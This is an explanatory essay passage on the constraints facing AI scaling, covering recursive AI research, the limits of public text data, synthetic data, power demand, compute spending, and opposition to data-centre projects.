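A self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems kept improving AI methods, would be a different process from the one the scaling explanation describes. It could continue with training compute fixed, so growth in scale could not be its immediate cause. Earlier scaling might still have been necessary to build systems able to do the research. Compute would probably grow as well, because more capable AI earns developers more money to spend on chips. The extra compute would matter more if some algorithms worked only at large scale.

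### Data, power and money

Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, 20 times as much as Meta used to train Llama 3, and that developers would use it all between 2026 and 2032. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, one pass over all this text would train a model of 15 trillion parameters and take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 54 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. Muennighoff and colleagues found that using the same text four times is almost as good as using fresh text, so developers could use considerably more compute than this. The supply of text therefore leaves room for much larger training runs, but not for many more increases like those between the early GPT models.

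Developers can also generate data with AI. Training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can make it worse, but Genewein and colleagues think developers can avoid this if the system improves its answers before learning from them. AlphaZero did this in chess by searching for better moves than its network first suggested, then training the network on the results. The method works best when a game, simulator or program can be used to check which answers are better, so data may run short first in subjects without such checks.

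Electricity is a more immediate limit. In 2025 Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that the largest training run of 2030 would use 4 to 16 gigawatts, where a large nuclear reactor produces about 1. If developers can stay at the frontier with training runs below 10²⁶ FLOP, as Kaplan of Anthropic suggests, they may never need that much power for a single run, though they would still need power for experiments and for serving customers.

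Spending can't keep growing at its recent rate for another decade. Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute in late 2026. If that grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would reach about $3.9 trillion after five years and exceed the present output of the world economy within nine. Once spending stopped growing, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 4.5 a year (1.5 from cheaper hardware times 3 from better methods) instead of 11. Even 4.5 may be too high, because having fewer chips for experiments could slow the search for better methods.

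The limit would be further away if AI made the whole economy grow much faster. There is little sign of this yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. AI companies' revenue has grown much faster, roughly tripling each year, but investors still pay for much of the companies' spending because they expect larger profits later.

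Public opposition could also limit the supply of compute. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the projects cancelled over the last three years were worth $85 billion.
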